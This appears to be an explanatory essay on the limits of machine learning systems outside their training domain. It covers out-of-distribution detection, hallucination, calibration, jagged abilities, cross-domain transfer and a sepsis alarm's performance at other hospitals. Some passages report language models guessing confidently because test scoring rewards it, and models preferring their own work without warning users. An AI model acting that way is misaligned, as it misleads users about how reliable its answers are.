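A more direct approach is to model the inputs themselves. A density model learns how likely each input is under the training distribution, and a developer could refuse any input that it rates as too unlikely. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues found that this can fail badly. They trained a density model on CIFAR-10 and measured its ratings in bits per dimension, where a lower number means a likelier image. The model rated photographs of house numbers, which it had not been trained on, as likelier on average (2.39) than its own training images (3.39).

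The same thing happened with two other types of density model and several other pairs of image collections. However, a model trained on house numbers did not rate CIFAR-10 images as more likely.

Part of the reason is that the most likely single outcome can be atypical. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and someone tosses it 1,000 times. The most likely sequence is all heads, with a negative log-probability of 0.74 bits per toss. A typical sequence has about 600 heads and a negative log-probability of 0.97 bits per toss, but there are so many such sequences that one of them nearly always occurs. A detector that rejects unlikely sequences would therefore accept 1,000 heads, even though that result is very strong evidence that someone has swapped the coin.

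The coin model in this example is perfect, so better modelling would not help. Li and colleagues explain that the chance that an input is foreign depends on how likely the input is among foreign cases compared with familiar ones. A density model estimates only how likely it is among familiar ones. In one of their tests, making a density model fit the familiar data less well steadily improved its detection of foreign images.

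### Four ways to build a detector

Researchers call the general task *out-of-distribution detection*. Most methods belong to one of four families:

- Output-based detectors flag an input if the classifier's confidence, or its highest raw score, is low.
- Feature-based detectors compare the network's internal activity on the input with its activity on the training data, and flag the input if the two are far apart.
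- Density-based detectors use a separate model of the inputs, often with corrections for the problem that Nalisnick and colleagues found.
- Outlier-trained detectors learn from examples of foreign inputs, either by becoming unsure about them or by putting them in an extra "none of the above" class.

Li and colleagues tested output-based detectors on 14 networks trained on ImageNet. When they set each threshold so that the detector accepted 95% of familiar images, it also accepted more than 60% of foreign images on average. Detectors also commonly reject familiar images, because a photograph that contains several objects may have more than one right answer, and that alone lowers the classifier's confidence.

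To test feature-based detectors, researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. A standard detector of this kind scored 53.7% on AUROC, a common measure of how often a detector rates a randomly chosen foreign input as more foreign than a randomly chosen familiar one. Guessing scores 50%, and a perfect detector scores 100%. Training had never required the network to tell cats from dogs, so its internal activity was much the same for both.

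A network trained on a narrow task may not learn the features that would show an input comes from outside its domain, so a detector that relies on the same network would lack those features too.

Outlier training supplies some of the missing features, but only for the outliers developers thought to include. Li and colleagues trained a classifier on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "none of the above". It correctly put bottles and cans in the "none of the above" class, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. In another test, training a network to make low-confidence predictions on outliers reduced its accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%.

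That drawback matters because a system can still get some foreign inputs right. A hospital with a new scanner would rather have a classifier that still works on its images than one that rejects them all. Li and colleagues argue that developers should decide whether they want a system to cope with a shift or detect it. They also call using ordinary classifiers for detection fundamentally flawed. This is too harsh as a practical verdict, since an imperfect signal can still catch many foreign inputs, but it is a fair warning against treating the signal as a guarantee.

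### When can detection be learned?

A detector usually has to learn from familiar data alone, because nobody can collect every kind of foreign input in advance. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) asked when such learning is possible. They call detection learnable if some algorithm, given enough familiar data, gets arbitrarily close to the best available detector's performance, whichever of the allowed foreign distributions it then meets.

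Their first result is that detection is not learnable in general if familiar and foreign inputs can overlap. Suppose 10% of familiar inputs and 50% of foreign ones fall in the same region. If 1% of all inputs are foreign, rejecting the whole region causes errors on 9.9% of inputs, while accepting it causes errors on 0.5%. If half of all inputs are foreign, rejecting it causes errors on 5% of inputs, while accepting it causes errors on 25%. The right choice depends on how common foreign inputs are and how many of them fall in the region, and a system can't learn either from familiar data.

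Detecting foreign cases can be impossible even when they don't overlap with familiar ones, because a finite sample does not show exactly where the familiar region ends. Depending on how tightly a detector draws the boundary, it will either reject familiar cases missing from the sample or accept foreign cases just outside the region.

Fang and colleagues also identify conditions under which detection is learnable, such as when the foreign images differ clearly from the familiar ones in both content and style. They conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere, and that different settings need different methods.

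Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, describe a detector for the favourable case in which every foreign input is more than some known distance τ from every familiar one. The detector accepts an input only if it lies within τ of a training example. It therefore never accepts a foreign input, and it wrongly rejects fewer familiar ones as the training set grows.

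The number of examples this requires may have no fixed limit unless the familiar data occupy a region of limited size, and even then it could be enormous for data as complex as photographs. The method also depends on knowing τ, which a developer has no obvious way to choose without knowing what foreign cases will look like. Still, the result suggests why detectors can do well in practice despite the pessimistic theorems, since many test sets have a gap between familiar and foreign data, at least in a suitable representation.

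### How well detectors work now

Recent test results fit this picture fairly well. *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026) divides foreign test sets into near and far ones according to how closely they resemble the familiar data. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) tests a detector that uses CLIP, a model that matches images with text. With CIFAR-10 as the familiar data, the detector's AUROC was 100% on handwritten digits (far) but 91.8% on CIFAR-100 (near). When the two CIFAR datasets swapped roles, it was 84.2%.

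Progress on near cases has been modest. *AOE* (2026) reports that plain confidence, the oldest and simplest signal, scores 88.0% on near cases with CIFAR-10 as the familiar data and 80.3% with CIFAR-100. *DUO* (2026), which builds its detector on an image-generating diffusion model, reports an average of 83.5% on near cases from the same two collections, against 79.4% for an earlier diffusion-based method. The set-ups differ too much for a close comparison, but the new detector is not obviously better than plain confidence.

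Far cases are not always easier. In the *AOE* results for CIFAR-100, plain confidence scored slightly lower on far cases (77.8%) than on near ones.

Making a classifier more accurate does not necessarily make unfamiliar inputs easier to detect. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar images on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet but with different training methods. Detection improved with accuracy up to about 76%, the level of the standard version, and then declined slightly. Some techniques that raise accuracy, such as blending training images, also narrow the range of the network's scores, so the scores for familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

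No detector was best for every network. The match between detector and training method explained 21% of the variation in scores, more than either the detector or the training method alone. Several of the top detectors performed best on the standard ResNet-50, the network researchers usually use to develop such methods. A developer who picks the top detector from a published ranking may therefore get worse results on a network trained differently.

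Krumpl and colleagues also separated two abilities that a single confidence score combines, detecting foreign images and predicting errors on familiar ones. Plain confidence distinguished foreign images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 90.7%, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 67.7%, so it tends to treat difficult and foreign images alike. GRAM, a detector that uses statistical patterns in the network's internal activity, scored 89.7% in both comparisons. However, GRAM was no better than chance at predicting which familiar images the classifier would get wrong, while plain confidence scored 84.8% at that task. A user who wants warnings about both difficult and foreign images may need two separate signals.

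Even a fairly good detector can raise mostly false alarms when foreign inputs are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are foreign, and the detector flags 5% of familiar inputs and 40% of foreign ones, roughly as in the tests by Li and colleagues. It raises 495 false alarms and 40 correct ones, and misses the other 60 foreign inputs. Only about one alarm in 13 is real, so staff who check the alarms may soon stop taking them seriously.

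### Why language models guess

A language model may guess instead of saying "I don't know", even though always having that answer available seems to give it an advantage over an image classifier. When researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of the computer scientist Adam Kalai and told it to answer only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains such errors in two stages. The first is pretraining, when a model learns to imitate a large body of text. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, the theory predicts that the model will answer at least about a fifth of birthday questions falsely. This holds even if the training text contains no errors, as long as the model is well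 calibrated in a certain basic sense.

False answers are avoidable. A simple program with a calculator and a list of stored facts could answer "I don't know" to everything else. Developers can make a language model more likely to do the same after pretraining, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests give them a reason not to. Most tests award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a guess with any chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the tenth gave partial credit at most.

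Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions reliably and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. It averages 70 points if it guesses but gets only 60 if it admits ignorance on the other 40, so admitting ignorance makes it look worse even though it makes no errors.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model in each question to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold t, and deducting t / (1 − t) points for a wrong answer. If p is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

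p − (1 − p) · t / (1 − t)

This is above zero only if p is greater than t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The guessing model then averages 60 + 10 − 90 = −20 points, while the cautious one still scores 60.

The arithmetic is sound, and the argument gives developers something specific to change. It is less convincing about how much false confidence comes from grading, because Kalai and colleagues did not train models under the new rules, though they cite OpenAI's results showing that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. The proposal also assumes that a model can estimate p. If the model's estimates are too high in an unfamiliar subject, it will still guess there, whatever the penalty.

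### Training a model to state its confidence

A model's behaviour already contains some of the information needed for better estimates. If its answers vary when someone asks the same question many times, the model is more likely to be wrong. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, used this to train two models, GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B.

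Researchers sampled several answers to each training question and recorded how often the most common one appeared. They then found how often answers with that level of agreement were right, and fine-tuned the model to give that figure as its confidence. The fine-tuned model could then give a confidence figure with a single answer, without repeated sampling.

The training questions covered academic subjects, school mathematics and general knowledge. Before fine-tuning, both models were overconfident and mostly stated one of a few high confidence levels, such as 85%, 90% or 95%. On new questions from the same three sets, fine-tuning cut GPT-4.1-mini's calibration error by an average of 57 percentage points. In mathematics, the error fell from 75 points to 4. The model also got better at stating higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Its accuracy barely changed, so the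 improvement came from reporting its confidence more accurately.

Steyvers and colleagues then tested the models on medicine, law and common misconceptions, none of which they had used for fine-tuning. Calibration improved there too, though by less. This is good evidence that a model can learn to report doubt in a way that carries over to other subjects. But both models had presumably been trained on a great deal of text about medicine and law in pretraining, so the test does not show that a model would notice a subject that was missing from its training altogether.

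The training signal can miss errors because a model can give the same wrong answer every time, as a person with a common misconception would. The link between agreement and accuracy may also differ between subjects, which could be one reason the gains were smaller in new ones.

Steyvers and colleagues also asked the models which of two questions they were more likely to answer correctly. Training a model to state a confidence figure did not reliably improve these comparisons, nor did training it on comparisons reliably improve the figures. Training on both tasks together gave broader gains. Much stronger models have since replaced the two tested here, so the size of the errors is a poor guide to current systems.

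## Do general-purpose models escape the problem?

If someone describes MYCIN's cholera patient to a current large language model, it will recommend replacing the fluid he is losing. Its training text covers doctors, illness, death and most other things people write about. General-purpose models have therefore escaped the oldest form of the problem, which was having almost no everyday knowledge. Their remaining weaknesses are harder to predict than MYCIN's, because a model may fail at one task and excel at a similar-looking one.

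### Measuring jaggedness

Researchers call this unevenness *jaggedness*. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) noted in the *International AI Safety Report* that leading systems could answer expert-level science questions but struggled to count the objects in an image or recover from basic errors in long pieces of work. The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence* points out that skill at one task often predicts skill at similar tasks in people, but not in language models. One of its examples is a word problem about how many kiwis a boy picks over three days, which mentions that five of the kiwis are smaller than average. Their size doesn't affect the total, but adding irrelevant details like this to simple word problems made several models do much worse.

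People are uneven too, so a useful measure has to compare a model with the human pattern. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, proposed one at Google DeepMind. For each task i, they take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ

They then limit each result to between −3 and 3, so that one extreme score cannot swamp the rest. The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of these results over N tasks:

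J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² )

where z̄ is their average. An index of zero means that the model is equally far above or below people on every task, so a uniformly poor model is as smooth as a uniformly brilliant one.

Their worked example has two tasks. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 15 questions, the human average was 6.24, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is 1.99 standard deviations above the average. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points. The model scored 41%, which is 1.02 standard deviations below the average. The mean of 1.99 and −1.02 is about 0.49, and each result lies about 1.50 from it, so the index is 1.50. The next model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 2.29 and 0.47 standard deviations above the human averages, for an index of 0.91, so by this measure it was both more capable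 and less jagged.

Two tasks are weak evidence, though. The index is then half the gap between the two scores, so it depends entirely on the choice of tests. If a third test were added on which both models scored 2 standard deviations below the human average, the index would be 1.70 for the older model and 1.76 for the newer one, reversing the trend.

The tests also have maximum scores. A model with full marks on both would be 2.50 standard deviations above people in mathematics and 1.57 above them on the puzzles, which gives an index of 0.47. Any model that approaches full marks will therefore look smoother, however uneven its other abilities are.

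The two results also use different human baselines, experts for mathematics and people in general for the puzzles. Compared with ordinary adults, both models would probably reach the limit of 3 in mathematics, which would raise their indices to about 2.0 and 1.3.

Morris and colleagues present the figures as an illustration and do not endorse the two tests. A serious estimate would need a principled list of tasks. They consider lists of cognitive abilities, practical skills and the jobs people give to AI systems, and each list could produce a different index for the same model. The index also depends on whether the model may use tools such as a calculator.

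### Uneven data and checkable rewards

One likely cause of jaggedness is uneven training data. A subject that seldom appears in the text barely affects the average loss, like a rare condition in the medical scans. A model can also appear skilled because it has seen similar questions before. The Yale Review reports that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming questions published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones. The earlier questions, or very similar ones, were probably in its training data.

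Some researchers think the problem has a more fundamental cause than uneven coverage. The same essay quotes Yann LeCun and Jacob Browning, who wrote in 2022 that a system trained on language alone "will never approximate human intelligence". This claim applies to fewer systems now that developers also train models on images and through trial and error.

Another suspected cause is training on *verifiable rewards*, which are scores a program assigns by checking the model's answers. In mathematics, for example, the program gives the model 1 point if its final answer matches the known one and 0 if it does not. Programming tasks come with tests that work the same way. No simple program can check whether a research plan is sensible or a letter of condolence is kind. Morris and colleagues suggest that training on verifiable rewards may increase jaggedness by pushing models towards specific goals,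 but they did not test this.

### How far training in one field carries over

The effects of verifiable rewards are hard to isolate because models trained with them are usually trained on mathematics, while models trained on human preferences are usually trained on conversation. A simple comparison therefore mixes the effect of the reward with the effect of the subject. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) separated the two effects.

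They trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base, a small open model with 4 billion parameters, using the same algorithm each time and 5,000 prompts per run. The prompts were competition mathematics problems, questions from many academic subjects, or chat requests. The reward came either from a checker that compared the final answer with a known one, or from a *reward model*, a separate network trained on human preferences to score whole responses. The reward model had no access to the correct answers.

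The table shows some of the results as percentages. The conversation score is based on how often a language model judged the trained model's responses to be better than a reference model's.

| Training prompts and reward | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, checker | 79.8 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
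| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Academic subjects, checker | 77.6 | 84.2 | 35.1 |
| Academic subjects, reward model | 78.6 | 78.0 | 47.8 |
| Half mathematics, half chat, reward model | 78.6 | 81.1 | 54.0 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics with a checker improved programming by 24 points, although the prompts contained almost no programming, and it improved conversation too. But conversation levelled off at about half the score achieved by training on chat prompts with a reward model. More checkable data did not help. General-Reasoner-4B, an existing model trained with a checker on 46 times as many prompts, scored only 30.3% in conversation.

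Two of these models were 0.6 points apart in mathematics and 31 points apart in conversation, so a developer who tested only mathematics would have seen almost no difference between them.

The judge and the reward model may share some biases, which would exaggerate the gap. Models trained with the reward model also wrote longer responses, but the chat-trained model still led by 77.0% to 62.8% on a second conversation test that corrected for length and formatting. The model trained on mathematics with a checker did slightly better on the hardest mathematics, scoring 14.3% on recent AIME problems, compared with 11.7% for the chat-trained model.

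Transfer can also be much stronger in one direction than the other. Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026), in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, trained four versions of Qwen3.5-4B, one each for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and writing database queries. They then tested each on the other three.

Training on mathematics improved results in all three other fields, most of all in general knowledge, where the score was 25.9 points above the original model's. Other training helped mathematics much less, and training on database queries hurt it most, lowering the score by 4.0 points. Overall, training in one field improved results in another in nine of the twelve pairs.

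These figures understate the trained models, because they are guaranteed minimums and not measured accuracies. For a test with m problems and n attempts at each,

guaranteed accuracy = measured accuracy − (1 + 1/√n) √( ln(2/δ) / (2m) )

where δ is the chance that the guarantee fails. With 4,096 problems, 64 attempts at each and δ = 0.05, the deduction is about 2.4 points. The version trained on database queries therefore lost only about 1.6 points of measured accuracy in mathematics, and the gain from mathematics to general knowledge was about 28 points. The asymmetry is real, but there is little sign that training in one field seriously damaged another.

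Part of the 28-point gain may have come from formatting. The general-knowledge checker accepted an answer only if the model put it inside a particular box command, and the mathematics training rewarded the model for doing the same. The model could therefore have gained points by learning to use the command on questions it could already answer.

An earlier study, *Can One Domain Help Others?* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2025), found more damage. The researchers trained two versions of Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics, programming or logic puzzles. The base model had only learned to predict text, while the other had already been fine-tuned to follow instructions. Mathematics and puzzles helped each other. Training the base model on ordinary mathematics problems raised its average puzzle score from 9.1% to 24.1%, and training it on one kind of puzzle raised its score on MATH500 from 56.4% to 68.4%.

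But the same mathematics training lowered the base model's average programming score from 67.5% to 60.6%. The average combines a rise from 70.1% to 82.0% on one programming test, HumanEval, with a fall from 64.8% to 39.2% on another, MBPP. If the model had become worse at programming, both scores should have fallen. The MBPP prompts included three worked examples and the HumanEval prompts had none, so the training may have affected how the model handled examples. Yin and colleagues, who used a different model and prompt format, found that mathematics training raised MBPP scores from 44.1% to 61.1%.

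Very narrow training did more harm. Li and colleagues also trained the base model only on CountDown, a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. Its CountDown score rose from 1% to 77%, but its average programming score fell to 29.6%. When the team mixed the game with ordinary mathematics problems, the programming score stayed at 64.2%. The instruction-tuned model lost only about 2 points in programming when trained on the game alone.

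The effect of programming training on math also depended on the starting model. After the training, the instruction-tuned model improved on MATH500 from 69% to 72%, while the base model fell from 56.4% to 50.8%. Li and colleagues found that the base model had picked up the rigid format of the programming data, which made it harder to extract its answers to other questions. Some of the apparent loss of skill in these experiments is therefore probably a formatting problem, though the difference may not matter to a user who needs a readable answer.

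In these three studies, whether verifiable rewards make a model narrow depends on how varied the practice is and what the model could do beforehand. All three used models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, far smaller than the leading ones, and the largest developers can train on a much wider mix of tasks and rewards.

### Tuning a model for one field

Developers often fine-tune a general-purpose model on text from one field, expecting it to become more expert there. In *Domain-Specific Jargon in Large Language Models*, Keng and Sun (2026) compared the general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with UltraMedical, a version of the same model fine-tuned on medical text. They found that the fine-tuning apparently did not make the model more expert in medicine.

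In the first test, the models read a clinical note and chose the right definition of a medical term from five options. The general model was right 76.1% of the time and the medical one 74.1%, a gap that could be due to chance. In the second, they had to decide whether a word in a note was jargon that a layperson would probably not understand. The general model scored 58.8% and the medical one 53.1%, compared with 50% for guessing.

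In the second test, the medical model got 368 cases wrong that the general model got right, and in 367 of them it had labeled an ordinary word, such as "tablet" or "addiction", as jargon. When the general model made a mistake, it had usually labeled jargon as ordinary words. The medical model was also more overconfident in both tests. When its confidence was high, its accuracy fell further below that confidence than the general model's did.

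The second test is weaker evidence against the medical model than it looks. Experts had marked all its terms as difficult for people with no more than a seventh-grade education. Keng and Sun reclassified a term as ordinary if an automatic comparison found its medical meaning close to an everyday one. When the medical model called such a term jargon, its answer counted as wrong even though it matched the experts' judgment. The overconfidence is better evidence of a problem because it also appeared in the first test, where the right answers are less open to dispute.

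Keng and Sun then split each answer into the direct contributions of the network's components and found that both models relied on much the same ones. In the medical model, however, a few components contributed more strongly to the answer "jargon". Adjusting the components' weights, which almost eliminated the contributions of two of these, raised the medical model's score from 53.1% to 56.1%. The same procedure slightly lowered the general model's score. Fine-tuning seems to have left the medical model's knowledge of jargon largely intact but made it apply the label too readily.

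One pair of models can't show that medical fine-tuning in general has this effect. UltraMedical's developers made many choices about data and training, and any of them could be responsible. Keng and Sun tried to train their own version for a cleaner comparison, but the results were not good enough to use.

Yin and colleagues have cleaner evidence, from mathematics, that fine-tuning can make a model better at one kind of problem but more uneven overall. They fine-tuned their small base model on 5,000 worked solutions. Its score on AIME, the hardest mathematics test they used, nearly doubled, from 7.7% to 14.8%. But its score on the easier MATH500 fell from 71.6% to 65.8%, and its score on a test of difficult science questions fell from 43.4% to 10.1%.

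Other attempts at specialisation work well. Zhu and colleagues note that companies have adapted open models to their own data and found that these beat larger general-purpose models on the intended task. Their own four models also improved in the fields they trained on, with guaranteed accuracy 9 to 51 points above the original model's. Fine-tuning can create an expert, but developers need to check that it has done so and what the model has lost in other fields.

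### Gaps that closed, and gaps that remain

Visual puzzles were Gemini 2.5 Pro's weak point in the jaggedness example, but models have since improved at them very quickly. The puzzles in the ARC-AGI series are meant to be easy for people and require little specialist knowledge. In May 2025, Chollet and colleagues reported in *ARC-AGI-2* that OpenAI's o3 scored 3% on the second version of the test. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize, the organisation behind the tests.

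The third version of the ARC-AGI benchmark replaced still puzzles with interactive environments. When ARC Prize released it in March 2026, people could solve every environment, while the leading models scored under 1%. That September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* had a reported score of 99.9%.

Scores depend on the test setup, however. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models but 70.3% with the standard one. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, gives 79% for Claude Fable 5.2 with the standard setup. Even the lower scores are far above 1%, but the 30-point difference between Astra's two results shows why Morris and colleagues wanted to measure the whole system as well as the model inside it.

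This is strong evidence against the view that such weaknesses are permanent. The Yale Review quotes Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said in late 2025 that models "generalize dramatically worse than people" and called the problem fundamental. He may still be right about how much practice models need. But a claim that language models could never solve the ARC puzzles would have been proved wrong within a year or two.

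Scores on everyday work have risen less evenly. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of an employee. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, *We tried to automate Epoch*, October 2026).

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models in the following month's round, and none met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score roughly the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Two Claude models reached contractor level on one task, analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings.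 They also preferred their own work to better work by people.

Hong and colleagues give several reasons why benchmark scores overstate practical ability. Benchmarks are often limited to tasks that are easy to grade, and developers sometimes train models to do well on them. Both may apply to ARC-AGI. A program can check whether a puzzle is solved, so a test that researchers build to expose a weakness can also be used to train models. That would explain how a model could improve so fast on the puzzles and still choose a poor research question.

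Epoch's standard is demanding, however. Most adults would also fail to do a professional researcher's work, so the results do not show that models lack the ordinary knowledge that MYCIN lacked. They suggest that much of the remaining weakness is in judgement, such as deciding what matters or when work is good enough. A model that prefers its own work to something better also gives its user no warning, which is a more familiar fault.

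The leading models are uneven even within technical fields. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that GPT-6 Astra scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, where Fable 5.1 scored 167. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, tested newer models on 206 tasks in 11 fields. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but called it bad at software engineering. Latent Space, however, tried GPT-6 Astra on its own practical tasks and described it as a fully capable AI engineer. Although the versions and tasks differed, these experienced testers disagreed strikingly about one family of models in one field.

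*The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) describes a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. The contrast between ARC-AGI and Epoch's tasks fits this description, as does the conversation gap in the experiment by Yin and colleagues. It is harder to establish that the gap is growing, because puzzles and research plans have no common scale. If Epoch's two rounds are comparable, Anthropic's best model gained 17 points on open-ended work in about a month, while OpenAI's gained none. A gap that narrows for one developer and widens for another may reflect training choices more than a limit of the technology.

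Yin and colleagues also showed that training on open-ended prompts with a reward model can narrow the chasm. This works when people can recognise a good response by reading it. It may work less well for a research plan, whose quality may not be clear for months, so the chasm could last longer there.

### Is specialisation unavoidable?

Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues, including LeCun, argue in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) that generality is the wrong goal, because a system with limited resources will always do better by concentrating them. They expect an AI that both predicts protein shapes and folds laundry to do worse at each task than a specialist. AlphaFold, which predicts protein shapes, is their main example of what specializing can achieve.

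The mathematical argument is based on the "No Free Lunch" theorem, according to which no learning method is best for every possible problem. Suppose a learner sees the first two entries in a list of three yes-or-no answers and must predict the third. There are eight possible lists, and any fixed rule for predicting the third answer is right for exactly four of them. A rule can do better only if some lists are more common than others, so a learner that succeeds must have assumptions that suit its problems.

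The theorem is correct, but it has weaker implications for real systems than Goldfeder and colleagues suggest. It gives equal weight to every conceivable problem, including an enormous number with no pattern. The problems people care about are a tiny, closely related group. Medicine, law and engineering involve the same physical world and the same human beings, and people describe all three in the same languages. The theorem therefore allows a learner that is very good at most of what people do, even though it rules out one that is best at every conceivable problem.

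Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Elon Musk have similarly objected that the argument confuses general intelligence with universal intelligence. They say a human brain could learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that real brains have limited time, memory and attention, so they can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. They argue that people feel general because they can't perceive their own blind spots. That is a fair point about the word "general", but it doesn't settle whether one system can cover the range of tasks humans can do.

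Their practical argument is stronger. When one network learns several tasks, the tasks can compete for its capacity or pull its parameters in opposite directions, which researchers call *negative transfer*. Many large models reduce this conflict by using only some of their parameters for each piece of input. Goldfeder and colleagues count this as specialisation inside a seemingly general model. If they are right, specialisation may be unavoidable, but nobody would have to use a narrow system, because one model can contain many specialised parts that share what they have in common.

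Training on many fields may help because what a model learns about technical language in one field is apparently useful in another. The general-purpose Llama model contained nine components that were among its best at recognising both medical and materials-science jargon, but not at answering ordinary yes-or-no questions. Chance alone would produce about two such components out of roughly 1,050. The theorems about world models give another reason to expect breadth to help, since an agent that must pursue many different goals needs a more accurate model of its environment.

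If tasks competed strongly for capacity, adding one should noticeably harm another. Li and colleagues found such harm after very narrow training, but much less when they varied the problems. Yin and colleagues replaced half of the mathematics problems with chat requests, keeping the same reward model, and the MATH500 score fell by only 0.2 points while the conversation score rose by 19.7. But a small model trained on 5,000 prompts may not have been short of capacity. Goldfeder and colleagues could reasonably answer that the conflict appears nearer the limit of performance, where AlphaFold works. The mathematics-trained model did better on AIME, which fits that answer, but only by 2.6 points.

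## What happens when a system is used beyond its design scope?

McCarthy thought MYCIN did reasonably well as long as its users had common sense and knew its limitations. Later systems have gone into hospitals, cars and law offices, where users don't always meet those conditions.

A system that is right 95% of the time on familiar cases still gets one in twenty wrong, so a mistake in an unfamiliar setting may be an ordinary error rather than evidence of a gap in the system's domain. If there is a gap, errors should cluster in one kind of case, at a rate well above the system's usual one. To measure that rate, investigators need to know how many cases of that kind the system handled correctly, and a report on a single accident doesn't include that number.

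### A sepsis alarm in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. In 2018, Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that scores each hospital patient's risk of sepsis. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it.

In Epic's own tests at three sites, the model's AUROC for distinguishing patients with sepsis from those without it was between 76% and 83%, where guessing scores 50%. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combines three outside tests, with a total cohort of more than 900,000, and reports a lower AUROC of 65%. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 47% to 83% across hospitals, so in at least one test the model did slightly worse than guessing.

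Andrew Wong and others at the University of Michigan had published one of these tests in 2021. At the alert threshold they studied, the model missed about two-thirds of the patients who developed sepsis. A hospital would not have learned this from the model's scores or Epic's published figures. Researchers found it by comparing the scores with patients' outcomes.

Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, suggest three possible reasons for the poor results. First, the model used antibiotic orders as an input. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so an alarm based on the order gives the doctor little new information, much as the scanner mark in the earlier example showed only where staff had sent the patient. Second, Epic had compared the model's scores with an outcome that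 did not follow clinical criteria for sepsis. Third, the model may not have generalized well to new hospitals.

Only the last of these reasons is a domain gap. The antibiotics problem would have made the alarms less useful at any hospital, including the ones that supplied the training data. Epic and the outside researchers used different outcomes, so they were partly measuring different things. The published record doesn't show how much of the fall from about 80% to 65% each reason explains, though the wide variation between hospitals suggests that the setting mattered a good deal.

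Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It uses a different type of model, and hospitals can fine-tune it on their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four US health systems, all of which had fine-tuned it. They set each site's alert threshold so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| Health system | AUROC | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Share of flagged visits with sepsis |
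|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 82% | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 85% | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 90% | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 92% | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better at every site than the old one, whose AUROC on the same patients ranged from 65% to 84%. This is good evidence that developers can reduce such a gap by removing design faults and adapting the model to each hospital. But because every site had fine-tuned the model, the study can't show how much the fine-tuning contributed.

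The same score still means different things at different sites. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its sepsis cases. The model did worst at the two sites made up only of large referral hospitals, whose patients are more complex and more often develop sepsis after admission. Wong and colleagues think the model more easily recognises infections that began outside the hospital. If so, differences in their patients would explain why the sites' results differ.

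The table excludes patients who developed sepsis before a blood count was available, because the model can't give reliable scores in a patient's first hour without one. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so an alarm that catches 60% of the remaining cases catches only about 42% of the total.

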